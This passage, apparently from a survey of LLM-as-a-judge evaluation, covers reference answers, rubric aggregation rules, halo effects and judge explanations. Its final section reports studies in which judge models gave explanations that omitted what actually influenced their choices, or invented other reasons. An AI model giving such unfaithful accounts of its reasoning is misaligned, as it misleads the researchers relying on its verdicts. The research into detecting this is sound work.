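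Krumdick and colleagues' comparison lacks this control. When a judge grades its own incorrect answers, the questions are always ones it got wrong, whereas other models' incorrect answers include some to questions the judge can answer. The measured gap therefore probably overstates how much judges favour their own answers. Choosing a judge that isn't one of the candidates removes self-preference, but not the mistakes the judge shares with them.

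### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A judge's own knowledge may also contradict the reference. Krumdick and colleagues told the judges in the prompt that the reference was always correct, but GPT-4o sometimes overruled references that were deliberately wrong. In one case, the reference swapped the definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts, a type of American savings account. GPT-4o pointed out the error and rightly marked the candidate's answer as correct, against its instructions.

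Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, measured how often judges depart from the reference. They used four sets of factual questions and 13 judges:

1. Take a question and its reference answer, such as "Shere Khan" for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*.
2. Choose a false replacement, either a random answer of the same type from the dataset or a plausible one written by GPT-5. The random replacement here was Bing Russell, the name of an actor.
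3. Write one candidate answer that matches the original reference and one that matches the replacement.
4. Have the judge grade both candidates against each reference.

The correct verdict depends only on whether the candidate matches the reference the judge was given. With the false reference, a judge should accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan". The table shows the results for random replacements on SciQ, a set of science questions.

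| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, false reference | Accepts an answer that matches the false reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% |

GPT-4o's 49.8 percent accuracy came from rejecting most answers, not from guessing. It rejected most true answers because they contradicted the false reference, as instructed, but it also rejected most false answers even though they matched it. Random replacements are often absurd, which makes this an extreme test. With plausible replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell less, from 99.1 to 77.1 percent.

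Lee and colleagues conclude that the judges rely too much on their own knowledge, and three results support this. The fall nearly disappeared when the new reference was the judge's own answer. It was larger when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

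This may also explain why GPT-4o followed the human references so well on finance questions it had got wrong. A model is unlikely to have firmly memorised the expense on Abigail's lease, and the judge can check the working in the reference.

Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference helped only partly, reducing its fall on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the fall to 66.2 points. In the 50 cases the team inspected, GPT-4o brought outside knowledge into its written reasoning and used it to override the reference.

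Lee and colleagues see this as a fundamental limitation of language-model judges that larger models don't overcome. Their results for GPT-5 suggest otherwise, since its accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. The reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B also did far better than the ordinary version. Training a model to reason may help where prompting it to reason does not, although the study didn't test this directly. GPT-4o's results may not apply to current judges.

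### Following the reference or judging the truth

GPT-5 accepts 98.8 percent of the false answers that match a false reference, so it will also follow the faulty references in MT-Bench. When a reference is wrong, a judge cannot both follow it and judge the answer's truth correctly, so whether it should follow the reference depends on what the judge is used for.

It makes sense for the judge to follow the reference when people have verified it, or when it contains something the judge can't know, such as a fact that changed after the judge was trained or a company's own accounting policy. The prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) is written for this use. Under it, the judge marks a candidate correct only if its final answer means the same as the reference, and may not use outside knowledge.

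Judging whether an answer is true matters more when nobody has checked the references, especially if the verdicts decide which answer a user gets or what a model is trained on. A judge that follows a wrong reference without flagging it passes the error on. Overruling references without saying so is also a problem, because researchers can't tell whether a verdict reflects the reference or the judge's own assessment.

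Krumdick and colleagues told their human annotators to grade as if the reference were correct, but to use a separate notes box to report any errors they found. A judge could do the same, giving its verdict in one field and listing possible errors in the reference in another. The team didn't try this with judges, but researchers would then know which references to check again.

A disagreement can also reveal an unclear question. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one error, in which the judge ignored the reference. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" The candidate had correctly answered a more obvious reading of the question than the one behind the reference, and the researchers found its answer hard to fault.

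If there is no reference, the judge can search for evidence. In an example from *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), Qwen3-14B accepted Steve Carell as the voice of a character in *SpongeBob SquarePants* and called this a well-documented fact. Given web search results that named Johnny Depp, it changed its verdict. Searching can still fail if the results miss the evidence or the judge misreads it. Searching also suits facts better than calculations. A search could find the IFRS 16 rule for Abigail's telephones, but the judge would still have to count nine months.

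### When there is more than one good answer

A reference answer can mislead a judge even if it's correct. On a news summarisation task, Kumar and colleagues gave judges the original article, which made their complaints about errors more precise. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82 percent of that gain. Without the article, judges did no better with the reference summary (balanced accuracy 0.552) than with only the summary they were judging (0.565).

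The likely reason is that two good summaries of an article can include different details, and a judge that compares them may treat the differences as errors. References helped on questions with a single answer. For open-ended tasks, giving the judge the source material therefore seems better than giving it one example of a good answer.

Another option is to give the judge examples with people's comments on them. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied whether messages that AI agents write on a user's behalf leak sensitive information or omit something the task requires. The answer depends partly on social norms. For each situation, they collected two example messages, and several people labelled and explained the problems in each.

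The researchers tested four judges, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 60 messages they had carefully labelled themselves. The table gives each judge's kappa with those labels.

| What the judge sees besides the task and the message | Leaks, mean of four judges | Leaks, GPT-5.5 | Omissions, mean of four judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| The other example message and people's comments on it | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
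| Both example messages and people's comments on both | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| No judge: the majority view of the people who commented | 0.62 | – | 0.39 |

The second row is the fairest test of how the comments help with a new message, because in the third row the judge can copy the comments on the message it is judging. The gain in the second row is moderate, and part of it may come from seeing another message rather than from the comments. Omissions in particular can be easier to spot when the judge has a second message to compare. With only 60 messages, the figures for individual judges are also uncertain.

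The comments had a larger effect on agreement between the judges. Across a much larger set of new messages, the mean kappa between pairs of judges rose from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 for omissions. This alone doesn't show that the verdicts became more accurate, since judges that read the same comments tend to agree even where the comments are wrong.

These results suggest that even fairly recent judges benefit from human guidance. However, the judges assessed each message separately, and the study didn't test whether the benefit is the same when a judge has to choose between two.

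### Choosing a fixed opponent

A reference answer should be as good as possible, but a fixed opposing answer, as in Arena-Hard, should be one that candidates can sometimes beat. If it always wins, researchers can't use the results to tell which of the losing candidates is better.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested this with 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0. Five judges compared every pair of models, and the team worked out how the models would rank if each one in turn were the only opponent. The table shows the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

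| Fixed opponent | Agreement with the ranking from all pairs | Agreement with a ranking from human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, mid-level | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, weak | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3, the strongest | 0.818 | 0.324 |

On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts didn't help distinguish the others. The choice of opponent mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. For each judge, agreement with the human ranking differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst opponents. When the judges compared all pairs, agreement differed by 0.18 between the best and worst judges.

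The human ranking is a rough standard of comparison, because it comes from votes on a public website rather than on these 750 prompts. Even the ranking from all pairs had an agreement of only 0.495 with it, lower than that of the ranking from Qwen3 32B alone.

A fixed opponent also requires more prompts. Suppose one model beats another on 55 percent of the prompts that separate them. The team calculates that detecting this difference reliably takes about 617 such prompts. With o3 as the opponent, only 45 percent of prompts separate a typical pair of models, so the test needs about 1,370 prompts in total. Even the best opponent would require about 1,010, more than the benchmark contains.

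Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs when there are no more than three models. To rank more models, they suggest comparing each one with a mid-level opponent, which researchers can identify by first running as few as ten prompts. The exception is when a study has a natural opponent. For example, Patwardhan and colleagues wanted to find out whether models match professionals, so the professional's work was the right opponent, however often it won or lost. But if most models come to beat it, those comparisons will no longer rank the models well.

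## How several criteria become one choice

So far, the choice between answers to the lease question has depended only on correctness. Many judges also have to consider completeness, clarity or other criteria, and an answer that is better on one criterion can be worse on another. Researchers call a list of such criteria a rubric.

Suppose a judge scores the two lease answers out of 5 on correctness, completeness and clarity. Candidate A, the terse answer with the right expense, gets 5, 3 and 3. Candidate B, the polished page with the wrong expense, gets 2, 5 and 5. The winner depends on how the judge or the researchers combine these scores.

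| Rule | Result on the lease question |
|---|---|
| One overall impression | Depends on the judge |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | B wins, 12 to 11 |
| Weighted sum, weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | A wins, 4.2 to 3.2 |
| Correctness first, other criteria break ties | A wins, 5 to 2 |
| A winner must be worse on nothing | No winner |

### An overall impression or a weighted sum

The simplest instruction is to consider all the criteria and pick the better answer overall. Some prompts look more rigorous but still leave the judge to decide how to combine the criteria. Under a sample prompt in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), the judge scores both answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness, then names a winner or a tie. The prompt has no rule for getting from the eight scores to the winner, so a judge could give the lease answers the scores above and pick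 either one.

A weighted sum makes the trade-off explicit. For each criterion, subtract B's score from A's, multiply the difference by the criterion's weight, and add up the results:

D = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ)

Here a and b are the two candidates' scores, and the weights w add up to 1. A wins if D is positive, B wins if it is negative, and they tie if it is zero.

For the lease answers, D = 3w₁ − 2w₂ − 2w₃, where w₁ is the weight of correctness. B wins with equal weights (D = −1/3), but A wins with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 (D = +1). The weights add up to 1, so D = 5w₁ − 2, and A wins whenever correctness has more than 40 percent of the weight.

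When all criteria have equal weight, a tidy layout can make up for a wrong expense. The influence of each quality also depends on how finely the researchers divide the criteria. If they split clarity into layout and wording, clarity counts twice as much relative to correctness as it did before, although nobody decided that it matters more.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source framework that scores an answer with a weighted sum. The judge checks each criterion in a separate run. The program then adds the weights of the criteria the answer meets, subtracts a penalty for each listed fault, and divides by the total of the positive weights.

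In one demonstration, an essay on the Industrial Revolution can earn 30 points for causes, 30 for effects, 12 for structure and 8 for covering Britain, and it loses 15 for errors. An essay that meets every criterion but contains errors scores 65/80, or 0.81. An error-free essay that meets every criterion except structure scores 68/80, or 0.85. Errors therefore lower the score only slightly more than poor structure does, which is easy to miss without working out an example.

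### Correctness first, or worse on nothing

Under a correctness-first rule, completeness and clarity count only if the two answers tie on correctness, so a wrong answer can never beat a right one by being clearer or more complete. But even a one-point difference in correctness, which may be random variation, overrides the other criteria. The rule therefore works best when correctness has few levels, such as right and wrong.

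The prompt should also name the tie-breakers, because judges told to put correctness first can call two correct answers a tie even when one is clearly better, as in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

Under the strictest rule, an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Economists call this Pareto dominance. Nobody has to choose weights, because such an answer also has the higher weighted sum under any positive weights. But the rule gives no winner when criteria conflict, as they do in the lease question.

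The number of comparisons this rule leaves undecided depends on how often the criteria conflict. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared language models on four criteria and also named an overall winner. The rule decided 78 percent of 30,425 comparisons. Where people had a clear overall preference, the rule contradicted it in only 0.9 percent of cases.

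Researchers can decide more pairs by agreeing on a range of weights instead of exact numbers. A candidate then wins only if it wins under every weighting in the range. If they agree that correctness deserves at least half the weight, A wins the lease comparison however they divide the rest.

On HUMAINE, Pan and colleagues let each of the four criteria carry between 20 and 40 percent of the weight. This rule decided another 756 comparisons, or 2.5 percent of the total, and contradicted people's clear preferences in 3.9 percent of them.

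They also tried to infer suitable weights from people's choices on a different dataset, using up to four earlier conflicts per person. The inferred weights decided 110 more comparisons. People had a clear preference in 106 of these, and the weights contradicted it in 16. Four choices are probably too few to determine how someone weighs three criteria, and that person may not weigh them consistently.

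### When the criteria leave the winner open

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether judges name a winner when the rubric doesn't determine one. Its questions are simple and generated, such as whether 66 or 11 is larger. Each answer passes or fails separately on correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. A program checks the answers, so the results on each criterion are certain.

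The main test has 4,200 pairs of answers. In 2,566 of them, one answer is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Another 289 pairs are equal on every criterion. The remaining 1,345 are conflicts, in which each answer is better on at least one criterion.

In this test, the judges saw only which answer was ahead on each criterion, for example "same, A, same, B, same", and not the answers themselves. The instructions stated the worse-on-nothing rule, required the judges to label every conflict as undetermined, and forbade weights, priorities and majority votes. The test therefore measures only whether a judge can apply the rule.

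Six open models with reasoning switched off made no mistakes on the 2,855 pairs without a conflict. On pairs with a conflict, they named a winner 9 to 81 percent of the time. Pan and colleagues also repeated the test with the two answers swapped.

| Judge | Named a winner despite the conflict | Named the same winner in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 81.1% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 5.4% |
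| Phi-4-14B | 22.4% | 12.3% |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6% | 4.6% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4% | 7.6% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.8% | 0% |

All 577 stable choices in the last column went to the answer that led on more criteria, which is the majority rule the instructions had forbidden. On the lease question, that rule would pick B, because B leads on two of the three criteria.

The majority rule doesn't explain all the unsupported winners, since most of them were not stable. GLM-4-9B showed position bias on 766 pairs, picking whichever answer came first in both orders.

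Turning on reasoning almost eliminated the problem. Three models judged every possible combination of results on the five criteria and broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts. They were also right in all 3,402 judgments without a conflict, so they weren't simply refusing to choose. The high rates in the table therefore probably don't apply to current judges that reason before answering.

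However, reasoning can't supply a rule that the prompt leaves out. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol the full text of 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. The model named no winners in 400 judgments when the prompt stated the rule, but it named a winner in 176 when the prompt didn't say how to trade off the criteria.

In 119 of those cases, or 29.8 percent of the 400, GPT-6.1-sol's output left out the premise needed to justify its choice, for example that correctness matters more than brevity. Pan and colleagues call this silent value completion.

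The two prompts also asked for different output formats, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. An unstated premise can be sensible. For example, most people would choose a correct answer over a brief one. But researchers who read only the verdict can't tell whether the judge relied on that premise or on a majority count.

### Agreeing with an expert for an unstated reason

A judge can match an expert even when the rubric doesn't determine a winner. Suppose the prompt for the lease question lists correctness, completeness and clarity without ranking them. The study will record a match if the judge and the accountant both give the most weight to correctness and pick A, or if they both pick B because it is better on more criteria.

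When the judge and the accountant choose the same answer, that is evidence that they set the same priorities where the rubric leaves them open. This agreement is useful if the researchers want the judge's choices to reflect expert priorities. But it isn't evidence that the rubric supports the choice, and another accountant with different priorities might choose differently. The researchers need to check separately whether the winner follows from their published criteria if they want to claim that it does.

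A judge can also apply the rule correctly and still disagree with the expert, because the two score the criteria differently. Pan and colleagues tested this without a judge, using MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and give an overall preference. They applied the worse-on-nothing rule to one person's criterion scores and compared the result with that person's overall preference. They then repeated the comparison using the other three people's average scores.

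On the 2,707 comparisons that both sets of scores could decide, the rule contradicted the person's preference 16 times (0.6 percent) with the person's own scores and 780 times (28.8 percent) with the average of other people's scores. The rule and the preferences were the same both times, so the whole increase came from differences in how people scored the criteria. Using one other person's scores instead of the average produced a similar gap.

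GPT-6.1-sol had the same problem on 23 MultiPref pairs where all four people had found the same conflict. Even with the explicit rule, it named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments. Each of those choices followed from the model's own criterion scores, which did not conflict.

On the lease question, a judge that overlooks the April start date might give B full marks for correctness. B would then score at least as well as A on every criterion and win under every rule in the table, whatever the weights. A good rule therefore can't make up for a judge that gets the underlying question wrong.

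### When one impression colours every criterion

The rules also assume that the judge scores each criterion independently of the others. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect, in which people who rate others tend to let a general impression influence their ratings of separate qualities.

If B's tidy presentation led the judge to raise B's correctness score from 2 to 4, B would win by 4.4 to 4.2 even with 60 percent of the weight on correctness. This halo effect can make the less correct answer win even when researchers chose the weights to prevent that.

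It may also explain part of the results from HUMAINE and MultiPref. People who already prefer one answer may score it higher on every criterion. The criteria would then rarely conflict, and people's own scores would predict their overall choice.

Measuring a halo is difficult because good answers often really are good in several ways. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty. The halo measure is the average correlation between criteria in the part of the scores that the model failed to predict. The correlation is high if a judge regularly gives the same essay unexpectedly high scores for both grammar and argument.

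Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on five criteria. Sunkavalli planned to compare them with trained people who had scored two sets of English essays on other criteria. The judges' average halo was 0.26 and the people's was 0.15, so the difference just exceeded the planned threshold of 0.10.

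This comparison mixed two languages and two sets of criteria, so Sunkavalli had 11 of the judges score the English essays on the same criteria as the people. When Sunkavalli then calculated halo for the judges and the people together, the result reversed.

| Comparison | Judges | Trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Planned: judges on Portuguese essays, people on English essays | 0.15 to 0.49 | 0.00 to 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other |
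| Same English essays, first set | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same English essays, second set | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two people on either set. But the people's figures rose sharply between the two calculations although their scores hadn't changed, so the measure evidently depends a great deal on who else is included. Sunkavalli also ran the second comparison only after seeing the result of the first, and considers the question unresolved. There is currently no good evidence that judges are more prone to halo effects than trained people.

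The audit found much clearer differences in severity. The harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average, on a 1,000-point scale. This matters less in pairwise selection, because harshness cancels out in the weighted difference unless it depends on the quality of the answer. On two of four sets of English essays, judges were harsher on better essays, which would narrow the gap between a good candidate and a weak one. On another set, they were harsher on weaker essays.

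Judging each criterion in a separate run can reduce the halo effect. When Sunkavalli tried this with six cheaper judges on the Portuguese essays, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This test was not part of the pre-registered plan, and it used single grading. Separate runs seem likely to help in pairwise selection too, but the audit didn't test that.

Judging each criterion in a separate run doesn't necessarily change a study's results. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) reached the same main conclusions whether judges saw one criterion at a time or the whole rubric. Separate runs also cost more, because with three criteria and two answer orders, each pair needs six runs instead of two.

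A program then combines the results using a rule that the researchers must choose in advance. If separate runs do reduce the halo effect, they will probably also reveal more conflicts between the criteria, which makes the rule more important.

### Agreement differs from criterion to criterion

Judge models agree with people much more on some criteria than on others, even when the models apply each criterion in a separate run. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, studied how chatbots respond to users who show signs of psychosis. They worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to write seven yes-or-no criteria. Two people and three judge models then applied the criteria to 64 responses.

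The two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80, then settled their differences to produce one set of labels. The majority vote of the three judges agreed with these labels at a kappa of 0.74. On individual criteria, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 for the majority vote and from 0.34 to 1.00 for single judges.

Agreement was highest on whether the response failed to suggest professional help and lowest on whether it encouraged or embellished the user's delusion. Reese and colleagues point out that a missing referral is easy to identify, whereas embellishment is more abstract. The overall figure of 0.74 obscures the weaker agreement on the delusion criterion, which concerns direct harm to the user.

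The figure for each criterion is uncertain because it is based on 64 responses. The two people had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so the study doesn't show how well the judges would agree with psychiatrists.

The wording of a criterion can also cause disagreement. In the Autorubric study, Gemini 3 Flash marked chemistry exam answers against 27 criteria, and Rao and Callison-Burch compared its verdicts with those of teaching assistants. In one run, kappa ranged from −0.39 to 0.93 across the criteria, with about 30 answers for each.

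The lowest figure was for a criterion that gave credit for partially explaining how two kinds of energy are related. Another criterion gave credit for a full explanation. When an answer explained the relation fully, the teaching assistants may have ticked only the second criterion, while the judge ticked both. If so, adding "but not fully" to the first criterion would remove much of the disagreement without improving the judge.

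A high weight doesn't make a criterion easier to judge. Rao and Callison-Burch also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash mark reports by three AI research systems. The questions came with 931 criteria, which AI researchers had weighted from 1 to 3. The table shows how well the two judges agreed with each other, not with experts.

| Weight of the criterion | Kappa, all three systems | Kappa, highest-scoring system |
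|---|---|---|
| 1: nice to have | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 2: supporting point | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| 3: core finding | 0.53 | 0.31 |

Kappa between the judges was lowest on the core findings of the best system. This somewhat overstates their disagreement, because their raw agreement on these criteria was 77 percent, slightly higher than on the nice-to-have ones. But each disagreement on a core finding changes the total three times as much as one on a minor detail, so a weighted sum can be less reliable than the average agreement across its criteria suggests.

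### Whether finer instructions help

One response to low agreement is to make the instructions more detailed. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested one version of this on 300 answers to patients' medical questions in *CQA-EVAL*. Six physicians rated some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence, with detailed guidelines for both and three physicians rating each answer.

The table shows how well the physicians agreed with one another. The figures are Randolph's kappa, which calculates chance agreement from the number of possible labels rather than how often raters use each one, so they aren't directly comparable with Cohen's kappa. The ranges come from two ways of processing the sentence ratings.

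| Criterion | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

Bologna and colleagues suggest that a physician can often check whether a single sentence is correct, but needs the whole answer to assess relevance. Spotting a missing warning is even harder, because the physician has to think of something the answer doesn't contain. Similarly, in the lease question, B's mistake is visible in the one sentence that charges 10,500 to 2023, but nobody can assess completeness from a single sentence.

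The finer instructions helped GPT-4o less consistently than they helped the physicians. With three-point ratings for each sentence, GPT-4o's agreement with the physicians rose for correctness and communication of risks but fell for relevance. When the team combined the sentence ratings into one yes-or-no verdict per answer, agreement fell on all three criteria.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that detailed instructions made judges' scores more stable across differently worded prompts, but barely improved the judges' ability to tell better answers from worse ones.

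Bologna and colleagues recommend matching the instructions to the criterion, with sentence-level ratings for correctness and whole-answer ratings for relevance. The correctness ratings don't have to cover every sentence. Ratings based on three sentences correlated strongly with ratings based on six, and took the physicians about as long as rating the answer as a whole. Sampling three sentences works better for averaging over many answers than for choosing between two, because the sample could easily miss the sentence in B about charging a full year's rent.

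## The judge's written reasons

On the lease question, the judge picked candidate A. Its written reason was that B charges twelve months although the lease started on 1 April. Such a reason raises three separate questions: whether writing it improved the choice, whether it describes what led to the choice, and whether an accountant would find it sound.

A judge's explanation can be sound even if it doesn't describe how the judge reached its verdict. A judge that always picks the shorter answer would also pick A, and could give the same explanation. An accountant would be right to find that explanation sound, even though the judge chose A only because it was shorter.

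### Reasons before or after the verdict

A language model writes its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. The explanation can therefore affect the verdict only if it comes first, so that the judge can work out the nine months before it chooses a candidate.

Many current models also reason at length before their visible reply. A judge that does this may have chosen a verdict before it writes the explanation, even if the prompt asks for the explanation first.

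Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured how much this built-in reasoning helps in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They had three small Qwen 3 models choose the better answer in pairs from RewardBench, with each pair shown in both orders and with reasoning on and off. They also tried to improve the non-reasoning judges by adding a rubric, a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet or seven worked examples. The table shows the results for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters.

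| Setup | Hard chat questions | Safety | Mathematics and coding | Mean of all four categories | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 1.0× |
| No reasoning, with rubric | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 1.3× |
| No reasoning, with reference | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 1.4× |
| No reasoning, with seven examples | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 83.6% | 8.2× |
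| Reasoning | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 1.8× |

Reasoning helped most overall, but a rubric worked better for safety, where the judge has to apply a specific policy. Even with reasoning, the smallest model stayed below 50 percent, the level of guessing, on hard chat questions and safety.

Jayarao and colleagues' figure of 1.8 times covers all computation, including reading the prompt. The bill can rise by more than that, because providers usually charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads.

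Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, counted tokens, the units of text that models process, and considered the increase from reasoning substantial. They found that reasoning helped mostly in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes made results worse, in some cases because it brought in irrelevant considerations.

More reasoning doesn't always help a stronger judge. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs at two reasoning settings. Its agreement on which proofs pass was 84 percent at both settings, while the cost rose from about $7 to $29. For GPT-OSS-120B, more reasoning raised agreement from 72 to 84 percent.

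Writing an explanation first also makes a judge look more certain. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured the spread of the probabilities that a judge assigns to the possible verdicts. When GPT-4o chose between RewardBench answers, the average spread was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

This probably happens because the judge writes out one line of argument and then gives the verdict that follows from it. On the lease question, a judge might at first give A a probability of 70 percent, then almost 100 percent after writing that B charges too many months. If it had written that B's figure was right, it would have given B a probability almost as high. A high probability after an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is correct. It also leaves little information for methods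 like TrustJudge, which add up these probabilities.

Without an explanation, GPT-4o chose correctly slightly more often on RewardBench (89.7 percent, against 88.4 percent with one) but slightly less often on MT-Bench (85.6 against 86.3 percent). The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 68.9 to 58.9 percent without explanations.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders directly in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, using two judges to check single answers against medical and scientific criteria. Writing the verdict before the explanation gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. They suggest that a faulty explanation can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict. However, the correct labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models, so accuracy here measures agreement with those models rather than with experts.

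In seven of the eight settings, explanations also supported the verdict more often when they were written after it than before it. This is unsurprising, because the judge can fit an explanation to a verdict it has already written. The higher agreement therefore doesn't show that the explanation gives the real reason for the verdict.

Explanations may also make verdicts less repeatable. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two fixed answers to each of 500 Arena-Hard prompts. On a rerun, 21.2 percent of outcomes changed when the judge reasoned first, compared with 5.6 percent when it gave only a verdict, but the share of ties rose from 18.5 percent with reasoning to 43.5 percent without it. The verdict-only prompt also dropped other instructions, such as writing an answer before judging, so the explanation may not account for the whole difference. Yorke had no correct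 labels and so couldn't determine which version was more accurate.

Reasoning first therefore seems worth the extra text when the verdict depends on a calculation, as in the lease question. There is less evidence that it helps with simpler judgments.

### Whether the reasons led to the choice

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision, and plausible if it convinces a reader. They can't confirm that an explanation is faithful by reading it, so they change the input and run the judge again.

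They can change a feature that the explanation cites. On the lease question, they could correct B's expense to 7,875 and change nothing else. If the twelve months were the reason for rejecting B, the judge should no longer reject it. They can also change a feature that the explanation omits, such as B's table. If removing the table changes the verdict, the layout mattered even though the explanation didn't mention it. Remeli and Hardt's experiment with repeated text changed verdicts in a similar way.

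A verdict that stays the same is harder to interpret. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a paper on explanations of refused requests, describes cases where several reasons each justify the refusal, so the request is still refused after one is fixed. Candidate B has the same problem, because its accrued expense of 7,500 is also wrong. If researchers correct only the expense, the judge may still prefer A for a good reason.

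*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels that should not matter affect a judge's choice. Six judges compared 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of short stories. After the two texts, the prompt gave an invented label for each, for example that one dated from 1950 and the other from 2025. The researchers swapped the labels and measured how much more often the judge picked a text when it had the favoured label. They also counted how often the judges' explanations mentioned the labels. The table shows some of the clearest results.

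| Judge | Label | Texts | Shift in choices | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date | Factual answers | 30 points | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Date | Factual answers | 37 points | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B | Author's education | Stories | 74 points | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B | Author's ethnicity | Factual answers | 3 points | 46% |
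| Gemma 3 27B | Author's ethnicity | Factual answers | 0 points | 25% |

The date labels changed many of GPT-4o's and Claude 3 Haiku's choices, but the models' explanations never mentioned the dates. Preferring a recent answer is harder to justify for a story than for a factual question, where it can be sensible but an honest explanation would mention the date.

By contrast, the judge often mentioned the ethnicity labels in its reasons, but they had almost no net effect on its choices. This doesn't prove that those explanations were false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model can mention a hint only to reject it.

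The experiment's design probably made the judges more likely to leave out what influenced them. The prompt for factual answers told them to consider correctness and clarity, which encourages them to explain a verdict in those terms whatever decided it. It also told them to give the verdict first and only a brief reason afterwards. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a current judge that reasons before its verdict would make the same omission.

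When a model explains its answer afterwards, it can omit reasoning that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a hint into a model's built-in reasoning and then asked why its answer had left something out. They classified the replies as disclosing the hint's influence, evading the question or inventing another reason. The study tested general models rather than judges, but a judge's explanation could also omit part of its reasoning.

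One proposed remedy is to make the judge commit to its evidence. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a procedure with three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages that support them, without giving a verdict.
2. The notes become final, and the judge scores both texts using only those notes.
3. The scores determine the winner, and the explanation may refer only to the notes.

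The team tested five small open models as judges, mostly on pairs of summaries with the same content. They first gave the judges false labels for who or what had written each summary, then revealed the true ones. With an ordinary prompt, the judges changed their verdicts in 76 to 85 percent of cases after seeing the true labels. With locked notes, they did so in 5 to 22 percent.

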